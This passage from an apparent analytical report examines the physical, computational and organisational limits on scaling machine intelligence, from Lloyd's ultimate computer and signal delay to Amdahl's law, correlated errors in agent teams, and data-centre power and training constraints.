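| Margolus-Levitin: switches per second between two states | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Bekenstein: bits stored in a one-litre sphere | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 |

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that used all its energy for computing. At the two-state rate, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated its memory from the number of states available to radiation with that much energy in one litre, and got about 2 × 10^31 bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows.

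Nobody could build such a machine with any known technology. All its matter would have to become energy, at about 590 million kelvin. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error per 10^10 operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and they interacted through electric and magnetic forces, the kilogram could perform about 10^40 operations per second. These are simple logical operations, so suppose each of Kurzweil's calculations takes a thousand of them. One kilogram could then run about 3 × 10^31 recognisers. Kurzweil was therefore wrong, strictly speaking, to say that the cloud has no natural limits. But the limit for a single kilogram is more than 10^19 times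 his trillion, and engineering constraints will stop the growth long before it reaches that limit.

### Signal delay

Nothing carries information faster than light, so the larger a machine is, the longer signals take to travel between its parts. Ho and colleagues point out that even in a vacuum, light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100's clock. In optical fibre, it travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, so a signal takes 100 milliseconds each way and can make only about five round trips a second between data centres there. An H100 completes about 370 million clock cycles during each round trip. Better cables would not help much, because even light in a straight, empty tunnel through the centre of the Earth could make only about 12 round trips a second.

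The delay matters only for work that has to wait for a distant result. A thousand data centres can work on a thousand separate problems at full speed. But if every step requires the latest results from both sides of the world, the whole system can take at most five steps a second, however many chips it has. Amdahl's law describes how such serial steps limit the speedup from adding processors.

Lloyd's one-litre computer has the same problem. In the time a signal takes to cross it, each of its bits can flip about 10^10 times, so its parts mostly work independently. Spreading the energy over more gates does not increase the total number of operations per second, because each gate slows down in proportion. Making the computation fully serial would require squeezing the kilogram into a black hole, which would cut its memory to about 4 × 10^16 bits.

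Signal delay is nevertheless a poor reason to expect machine intelligence to stop near human level. Light in fibre travels 2,000 kilometres in the 10 milliseconds that a nerve signal can take to travel 10 centimetres, so a machine spread across western Europe could coordinate its parts about as quickly as a brain with nerve fibres of that speed.

Takahashi considers a system that reduces the effect of the delay by stationing copies of itself near where it needs to act. The copies could respond to events without waiting for the centre, but they would have to stay in agreement. By the CAP theorem, when a network failure cuts copies off from each other, they must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. Takahashi concludes that a system cannot keep gaining an advantage over its rivals just by adding copies. He accepts that many of these difficulties disappear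 if the system can wait, so his argument applies mainly to fast competition, and a long research project would lose much less.

### An intelligence score with a maximum

The number of operations a machine performs is not a measure of its intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure for any agent, human or artificial. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and calculate it as

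Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125, or about 0.59. A perfect agent, earning the maximum reward of 1 in each, would score 0.875. Even with every environment included, the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

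Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that attains the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. The score uses the same weights, so no other agent can score higher. Real machines can only approximate AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce the next observation.

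This ceiling comes from the choice of scale, since any average of numbers between 0 and 1 has a maximum. It therefore doesn't settle whether intelligence itself has a limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, illustrates this with chess. If perfect play scores 1 and each program has a score I below 1, relabelling the scores as 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. The ceiling disappears, although no program plays any better. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but adds that a tiny difference near the top of it might still decide which agent survives, as split seconds decide a race.

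The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum when measured with another. The theory therefore gives no way to place people on the scale.

### More speed or more intelligence

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is rapid growth in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants are thinking programs. If the whole simulation runs twice as fast, the inhabitants make the same decisions in half the time, and notice only that the outside world seems to have slowed down. If the inhabitants speed up but their surroundings do not, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much more anyone can learn from the same information this way.

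The extra resources could also support more inhabitants, which is closest to running more copies of a model. Each inhabitant would be no more intelligent than before, but the society may invent things faster, and might even count as one larger intelligence, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubts that this continues indefinitely as the society grows, and sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

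Hutter accepts that speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice. A chess program that looks further ahead plays better, so a faster computer will win more games under the same time limit. But many learning algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible answer, and more time does not help them.

### Problems that resist more computing

Some problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. The standard example is deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a new program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist. Alan Turing proved essentially this in 1936, and computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

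Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no physical device can escape this limit. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary one could compute anything it can, given enough time and memory. If brains obey the laws of physics, the same limit applies to people. The limit rules out only a method that works in every case. Programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a more intelligent machine could do so for many more programs.

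Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. Suppose a problem has n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the right combination is to try them all. There are 2^n combinations, so each additional choice doubles the work. A trillion is about 2^40, so a trillion times the compute would let the search handle only about 40 more choices. With the best quantum method for blind search, the same increase would add only about 80.

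*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) applies the same arithmetic to the universe. Lloyd has estimated that the universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations in its history. That would be enough for a blind search through every combination of fewer than 400 yes-or-no choices.

Encryption depends on this kind of growth. A common type of key has 128 bits. A chip that tested 10^15 keys per second, far faster than any real chip, would need about 10^16 years to try every possible key. A trillion such chips would still need about 11,000 years.

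### Can heuristics avoid the search?

Few of the problems that people care about require a blind search. In 2006 a group of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. There were far too many possible routes to check one by one, but the mathematicians could rule out huge numbers at once. Engineers often don't need the best answer, so they use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually find a good one.

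Learning in stages can save even more. Özkural stresses that the computation needed to learn a concept grows exponentially only with the part the learner does not already know. Finding a 400-bit idea in one blind search would take about 10^120 trials. If the idea breaks into ten 40-bit parts, and the learner can tell when each part is right, ten searches will find it in about 10^13 trials. This supports Kurzweil's picture of a hierarchy that builds each level on the one below. Learning in stages works only if the learner can detect progress along the way. That is impossible when guessing an encryption key, because a guess with all but one bit correct is no more useful than a random one.

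In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh grants that heuristics solve many problems that are intractable in the worst case, but argues that heuristics have limits of their own. A theorem by Johan Håstad gives good mathematical support for this. It concerns long lists of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three yes-or-no choices goes the right way. Making every choice by tossing a coin satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than that for every list, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. The proof assumes that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, which nearly all computer scientists believe.

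Håstad's result covers guarantees that must hold for every possible list, but the lists that arise in engineering usually have patterns that a good method can exploit. The objection therefore defeats any claim that exponential search puts a general ceiling on intelligence. A trillion more recognisers add little if they only try more combinations, but they could help a great deal if they find patterns that let them skip most combinations.

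### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e will stay within an acceptable error a for d × log₂(a/e) days. When d is two, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measuring a million times more accurately extends it by about 40 days, and a trillion times more accurately by about 80.

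The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If he was right, each improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less than the last. Detailed forecasts might then never reach beyond a few weeks, even with faster computers, because computing power cannot replace missing measurements.

A machine that cannot predict a system may still be able to cope with it. Engineers build bridges that survive storms without forecasting each gust, and pilots correct for turbulence as it happens. Chaos therefore limits long-range plans that depend on exact prediction, but has much less effect on plans that allow for corrections.

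### How high is the ceiling?

Walsh combines several of these points in his "limits of intelligence" argument. Any thinking machine is subject to physical limits such as the speed of light, and he suggests that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its own complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, an apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group, which comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. This example is weak because that link is disputed.

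He argues against the idea of runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but also no reason that the limit must be far above it.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh point by point. He agrees that there are limits and had used many of the same arguments himself, but he thinks the physical and theoretical limits may be so far away that they never affect how fast machine intelligence appears to grow. He also argues that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His suggestion that physical constants might change over time is much weaker, because physicists have no accepted measurement of such a change.

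They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each generation of a system improves by half as much as the last, its intelligence will never more than double. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms keep shrinking although the total grows without limit. Both are right about their series, but neither series comes from data on AI. Yampolskiy's total also grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million terms. A process with a ceiling of 1,000 could easily exceed that. For practical purposes, how high the ceiling is and how quickly a system can approach it matter more than whether one exists.

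Games give the clearest evidence of how high the ceiling is, because some of them have an exact one. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had already come close to perfect play, losing fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. In chess, computer programs overtook the best humans around the turn of the century and kept improving. The table adds two of the other limits.

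| Task | Ceiling | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | A certain draw | At the ceiling |
| Draughts | A draw, proved in 2007 | The best came close |
| Chess | Perfect play exists, but nobody has computed it | Well below the best programs |
| Deciding whether any given program will stop | No general method exists | Under the same limit as machines |
| Weather forecasting | Range grows at best with the logarithm of accuracy | Well below computer models, without their help |

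Knowing that a ceiling exists therefore does not tell us where it is. The ceiling was near the best human level in draughts, a relatively simple game, and well above it in chess. Science, engineering and politics are far more complicated than either game, which leaves more room for improvement, though progress in them also depends on experiments and other people's decisions.

The physical limits on people, such as skull size and the brain's energy supply, are also particular to people and have no connection with Landauer's bound or the speed of light. It would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just below a limit that applies to all machines. Hutter similarly argues that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and sees no good reason to put humans near the top of the scale. He doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but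 says he cannot rule it out. Walsh himself predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

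## Theory: what further parallel learners can add

Even if the limit on machine intelligence is high, adding learners may not bring us close to it. The learners may have to wait for one another, spend their time exchanging messages, or all make the same mistake. A simple formula describes each of these losses, and another describes the case where extra learners help most, a search in which somebody can recognise the right answer.

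### Steps that have to wait

In the 1960s some engineers expected the next big gains in computing speed to come from linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disagreed. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and these seemed to need to run in sequence. He thought that a specialised machine might halve this share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit any machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

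His paper contains no equation, but others later turned the argument into Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, N processors finish the job faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s is 1 per cent, extra processors shorten only the other 99 per cent of the job, so the speed-up can never exceed 100. A hundred processors give a speed-up of 50, a thousand give 91, and a trillion give almost exactly 100. The parallel exponent λ is therefore close to 1 for the first few processors and falls towards zero as more are added. Faster processors would still help, because they shorten the sequential part too. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

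*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work was sequential, so the law would allow speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The group achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

The group had made the problems larger to suit the machine. Engineers who get more processors usually simulate something in finer detail, which adds parallel work and leaves the sequential part about the same. If s′ is the sequential share of the running time on the parallel machine, the speed-up is

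S = N − (N − 1)s′

With s′ at 1 per cent, 1,024 processors give a speed-up of about 1,014.

Amdahl's law describes how soon a given job can finish, while Gustafson's formula describes how much work a machine can do in a given time. By Gustafson's formula, a trillion learners could study a million diseases at once. But if a cure for one disease needs ten trials, each designed from the results of the last, extra learners can't make the trials overlap. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of AI agents broadly followed Amdahl's pattern, gaining more on tasks with less sequential work.

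*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same mathematics to people working with AI agents. The sequential part is whatever is new about a task, which the paper assumes a person has to think through. Adding agents then lets people take on more routine work but does not speed up the novel part. The argument depends largely on that assumption, which would fail if agents learned to handle the novel part themselves.

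### The cost of consulting everyone

Under Amdahl's law, extra processors can become useless but never slow the work down. Adding agents that have to keep one another informed can slow it down, because every message takes time to write and read. A thousand agents, like a thousand people, have 499,500 links if they all talk to one another, but only 999 if they form a tree in which each agent below the top reports to a single superior.

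Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds this cost to Amdahl's law. In his universal scalability law, the output of N processors relative to one is

C = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The s term represents time spent waiting for sequential work, as before. The κ (kappa) term represents time spent keeping each pair of processors consistent, which Gunther compares to Brooks's law. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

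The peak is easiest to find from 1/C, the time that a fixed job takes:

1/C = (1 − s)/N + κN + (s − κ)

The first term falls as more processors share the work, the second rises as they consult one another, and the third stays the same. The job takes least time when one more processor would cost as much time as it saved. That happens when (1 − s)/N² = κ, so the best number of processors is

N* = √((1 − s)/κ)

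Suppose s is 1 per cent and κ is one millionth. Output peaks at 995 processors, which do 83 times the work of one. Ten thousand processors do only 50 times as much as one, and a million do slightly less than one. For output to keep rising up to a trillion processors, κ would have to be about 10^-24.

Nobody would knowingly run a system so far past its peak, and *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) finds that hardly anyone except Gunther has studied that region. In practice, designers would try to lower κ. Gunther's example of a task with zero κ is parallel text search, because each processor can search its own documents. An online reservation system has a positive κ, because every processor needs an up-to-date record of the seats the others have sold.

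Teams of AI agents have this overhead too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested up to nine agents, found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that more structured coordination can control this overhead. A tree is one such structure, but its messages have to pass through several agents. If every superior has ten subordinates, a report from one of a trillion agents at the bottom takes 12 steps to reach the top.

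### Shared mistakes

Suppose N learners estimate the same quantity and somebody averages their answers. Each learner's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two learners have correlation ρ. The variance of the average then contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by N², which simplifies to

Variance = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Averaging cancels the errors that differ between learners but leaves the ones they share. If learners' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, averaging even an unlimited number of learners leaves a tenth of the variance, so the typical error can't fall below about a third of a single learner's.

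Independent learners would have a variance of σ²/N. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number, the number of independent learners who would do as well:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Statisticians have long used this correction for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to teams of language models. The formula is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of s, so it has a similar ceiling of 1/ρ.

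| Learners | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| A trillion | 100 | 10 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.1, the first hundred learners are worth 9.2 independent ones, and the rest of the trillion add less than one more.

The correlation might fall as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna consider ρ = c/N^β, where c and β are constants they fit to each team. If β is zero, the effective number of learners has a ceiling of 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c. With c = 1 and β = 0.5, a trillion learners would be equivalent to about a million independent ones. But for the correlation to keep falling, new learners would have to keep adding something different, which is hard for copies of one model.

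Discussion tends to raise the correlation. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's simplest model, each round of messages removes a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement. If a team starts at ρ = 0.1 and each round removes a fifth of the disagreement, three rounds raise ρ to 0.54 and lower the ceiling from ten to less than two. Hearing from ten colleagues once has about the same effect as hearing from one colleague ten times. However, this ρ measures agreement of any kind, including agreement on the correct answer, which reduces diversity without reducing accuracy.

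### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a result about juries whose members vote independently on a yes-or-no question, each with a chance p of being right. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as it grows. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) derives this limit from the law of large numbers: as the jury grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half. With p at 60 per cent, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If p is only 40 per cent, however, a large jury is almost certain to be wrong.

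Shared mistakes can undo this result, but ρ alone does not determine how badly. In each row of the table, a single voter is right 60 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.1.

| How voters share mistakes | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| On a random tenth of questions they all cast the same vote, and otherwise they vote independently | 96% |
| Questions vary in difficulty, roughly along a bell curve | About 74% |
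| Each voter is right 75.5% of the time on half the questions and 44.5% on the other half | 50% |

The result in the middle row is close to the 73 per cent that ten independent voters would achieve, so the effective number is a good guide there. In the last row, a trillion voters do worse than one. They make independent mistakes on any given question, but on half the questions each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a large vote is almost certain to get those questions wrong.

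Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence, which most such theorems assume together, are in fundamental tension. The last row is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some later theorems reach the opposite conclusions to Condorcet's, namely that huge groups remain fallible or that the best group size may be small.

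### Searching with a checker

In a vote the right answer has to be popular. In a search it only has to turn up once, provided somebody can recognise it. If each independent try succeeds with chance p, all N tries fail with chance (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance p that a single try succeeds is one in a thousand, a thousand tries have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 4,600 tries have a 99 per cent chance. If p is one in a trillion, a trillion tries would also have a 63 per cent chance. The tries can all run at the same time, without exchanging messages until one succeeds.

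If p is zero on a problem, no number of tries helps, and an average over many problems can hide this. Suppose p is two in a thousand on half of a set of problems and zero on the rest. The average is still one in a thousand, but a thousand tries now solve only 43 per cent of the problems, and no number of tries solves more than half. Samples from one model all fail on the problems that the model can't solve. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat independent samples as having zero correlation by construction, which is true only of the random choices in each sample. On one of their tests, the agents agreed almost completely before they had exchanged any messages.

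The checker matters just as much. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, a thousand tries will produce, on average, one accepted answer that is right and about ten that are wrong, so an accepted answer is right only 9 per cent of the time. More tries produce more right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A second check with the same error rate but independent mistakes raises the figure to 91 per cent.

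Huge searches therefore suit formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step, and programs with thorough tests. They are much less suited to choosing an economic policy, because testing a policy may take years and still leave people arguing about the result.

### When a hierarchy loses the signal

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) combines in one theory correlated mistakes, the loss of information in messages, and the limit on how much text a language model can read at once. A model that can read 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once can take in 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each. A larger team needs a hierarchy, in which some agents combine reports and pass the result upwards.

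Without that reading limit, a hierarchy would be no more accurate than a single agent. Liu and colleagues prove that one agent who reads every report can decide at least as well as any agent working from summaries of them, because a summary can lose information about the question but cannot add any.

They then analyse yes-or-no questions. Agents at the bottom vote in groups of b, and an agent above each group takes the majority and passes on one vote, which is combined with others in the same way. The edge over guessing is twice the accuracy minus one, so an agent who is right 52.5 per cent of the time has an edge of 0.05. Each message preserves only a fraction γ of the edge. When the edge is small, one layer multiplies it by about

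Gain = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

Here g is the factor by which a majority of b independent voters increases a small edge. For groups of five, g is 1.875. With probability ρ the whole group casts the same vote, in which case taking a majority adds nothing. If the gain is above 1, the edge grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If the gain is 1 or below, the edge shrinks towards zero, and the agent at the top of a deep hierarchy is practically guessing.

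The table applies the theory to groups of five with γ = 0.6, values that Liu and colleagues used in a simulation.

| Correlation ρ | Gain per layer | Accuracy at the top of a very deep hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 50% |

Growth changes to collapse at ρ ≈ 0.24. At ρ = 0.5, a hierarchy of ten layers has almost ten million agents at the bottom. If each is right 52.5 per cent of the time, the agent at the top is right at most 50.6 per cent of the time, which is less often than any single agent at the bottom.

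Even above the threshold, the edge can grow very slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents at the bottom when each message carries a single vote. With the values in the first row, doubling a small edge takes about 13,000 times as many agents. Letting one agent think for longer may use the same computation better. Under the theory, a hierarchy is the better choice only if its edge grows faster with added computation than a single agent's does.

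Liu and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations built on the theory's own assumptions, so it applies to majority votes and may not carry over to real agents, which can also send their reasons for a reader to check. The theory is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that each group's shared mistakes are independent of every other group's. Under that assumption, a deep enough hierarchy with perfect messages would approach certainty at any correlation below 1. But if all the copies had learned the same falsehood in training, every branch would pass it up the hierarchy.

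### Which limit applies to which task

| Kind of task | What limits extra learners | What N learners can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Answering unrelated questions | Almost nothing | About N times the output |
| Experiments that each depend on the last | Waiting | A speed-up of at most 1/s |
| Updating one shared plan or database | Mutual consultation | A peak at √((1 − s)/κ) learners |
| Averaging estimates that nobody can check | Shared mistakes | The accuracy of at most 1/ρ independent learners |
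| Finding a proof, or a program that passes its tests | The chance per try and the quality of the checker | Success with chance 1 − (1 − p)^N |
| Turning millions of votes into one decision | Reading capacity, lossy messages and shared mistakes | Growth or collapse, depending on the gain per layer |

Large projects usually contain several of these. A drug company could use a billion learners to search for promising molecules, but it would still have to wait for a clinical trial.

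These results treat the learners' skill as fixed, but a real system can train on its own successes. If training on one solution doubles p on similar problems, the next search needs about half as many tries. A solution may also help solve problems on which p was practically zero before. Such improvements could matter far more than the number of learners.

Developers can also make the learners less alike by using different models, training data or tools. Lowering ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from ten effective learners to 100, far more than any number of extra copies could add. The instant sharing that Kurzweil counts as an advantage of machines can also make their mistakes more alike.

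How skill is distributed matters too. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example from a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding. Three independent jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right majority verdict 78 per cent of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right 10 per cent of the time, the average skill is the same, but the majority is always right.

The task is often the easiest thing to change. Gustafson's group, for example, enlarged its simulations. An operator with a trillion copies would have little reason to make them all vote on one question when they could work on a billion questions in teams of a thousand.

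## Observation: what holds back the growth of the cloud

No company can run a trillion copies of a leading AI model today. By Kurzweil's figures, a trillion recognisers would fit on a few hundred chips, but a copy of a modern model needs much more than a recogniser does. The supply of chips, memory, electricity and money limits how fast the cloud can grow. Training one very large network is harder still, because its parts have to exchange results at every step.

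### From chip to site

An AI chip fetches data from stacks of fast memory beside it, but fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) that an H100 can multiply and add about 300 pairs of numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte. The chip is therefore partly idle unless it uses each fetched number many times.

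NVIDIA's recent racks connect 72 chips closely enough to work on one model together. One such rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. Slower cables join the racks in a building. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Long-distance fibre links separate sites.

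### Power

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, not counting cooling. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order at the top is uncertain.

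*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year. Growth has since sped up. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The sites now under construction would not keep up that pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is a little more than one doubling in 18 months, a rate of one every 16 months. But Epoch AI lists only projects where construction has started, and the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a bigger site could still open by then.

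Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to a leading system in 2030 with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. If a single site started with New Carlisle's power and doubled it every ten months, it would reach 9 gigawatts in mid-2029. Doubling every 16 months would delay that to early 2031.

The world generates far more electricity than this. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is an average of 108 gigawatts and just under 3 per cent of global electricity. The harder problem is getting a gigawatt to one place quickly, since power lines and generating plants can take longer to build than the data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first Colossus site partly on gas turbines while it waited for a larger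 grid connection.

### Chips, memory and money

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI put it at the equivalent of 760,000 H100 chips in May 2026. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The largest site's capacity is equivalent to only about 4 per cent of that total, so it could keep growing faster than chip sales for years before the supply of chips limited it.

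Memory has been scarce. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory in AI chips, said that customers had already booked its entire output for 2026. Two months later, as demand from data centres surged, its rival Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers. A shortage can limit how many copies run, because each copy needs memory for the text it is working on. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill the fast memory and force operators to move some of this material to slower memory.

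Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and were projected to invest $600–700 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). After the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their plans at about $725 billion. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital investments by these four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or use up savings. In August it studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

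Spending on AI cannot keep doubling for long. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, and three more doublings would bring it to 11 per cent. Once spending growth slowed, chips would have to improve faster for total computing to keep growing at its present rate.

### Splitting one training run

A developer with enough chips and power still has to make the chips work together on the same neural network. At each training step, the network processes a batch of text, and the system works out how every weight should change for the network to predict that text better. This set of changes is called the gradient. The system then updates the weights and starts the next step.

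The simplest way to divide a training step among chips is by data. Each group of chips holds the whole network and processes a different share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, which requires each group to receive about two numbers per weight. With a trillion weights and two bytes per number, each group receives about four terabytes per step.

If a network is too large for one chip, the network itself also has to be split across several. Developers can divide the arithmetic within each layer, but the chips then need very fast links because they have to combine partial results at every layer. Developers can also give different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line, or put each expert on its own chip and send it only the inputs it handles.

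An assembly line wastes time while it fills and empties. If a batch passes through P stations in m pieces, the idle share of the time is

Idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With eight stations, the chips are idle 87.5 per cent of the time if the batch is left in one piece, and 11 per cent if it is cut into 56. Newer schedules can fill almost all the gaps, but they still need many pieces, and cutting a batch too finely makes each chip spend more of its time fetching weights from memory.

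Whichever way developers divide the work, no group can begin the next step until the averaging is complete. One slow chip or cable therefore delays all the others.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches would give more chips something to do, but their value runs out. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, much like an opinion poll, and beyond a certain size a larger sample hardly changes the answer. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed that a step with a batch of b tokens improves the network by

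ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B/b)

Here ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and B is the critical batch size. A batch of size B gives half the maximum improvement, a batch of 10B gives 91 per cent, and a batch of 100B gives 99 per cent, so the second tenfold increase in chips adds only about 8 percentage points.

B grows as the network gets better, because finding its remaining errors takes more examples. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that B rises as the one-sixth power of training compute, so a million times the compute allows batches ten times as large. They also cite a measurement with an exponent of 0.33, which would allow batches about a hundred times as large. Researchers have not settled which exponent is right for the largest models, and the difference strongly affects the size of the largest possible run.

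### The largest possible run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these constraints to calculate how much computation could fit in a three-month training run. The absolute limit comes from steps that must run in sequence, as in Amdahl's law.

1. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications. One training step passes through the layers forwards and then backwards, which makes 400 multiplications in sequence.
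2. Each multiplication, with the messages that go with it, takes at least 9 microseconds however many chips share it. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
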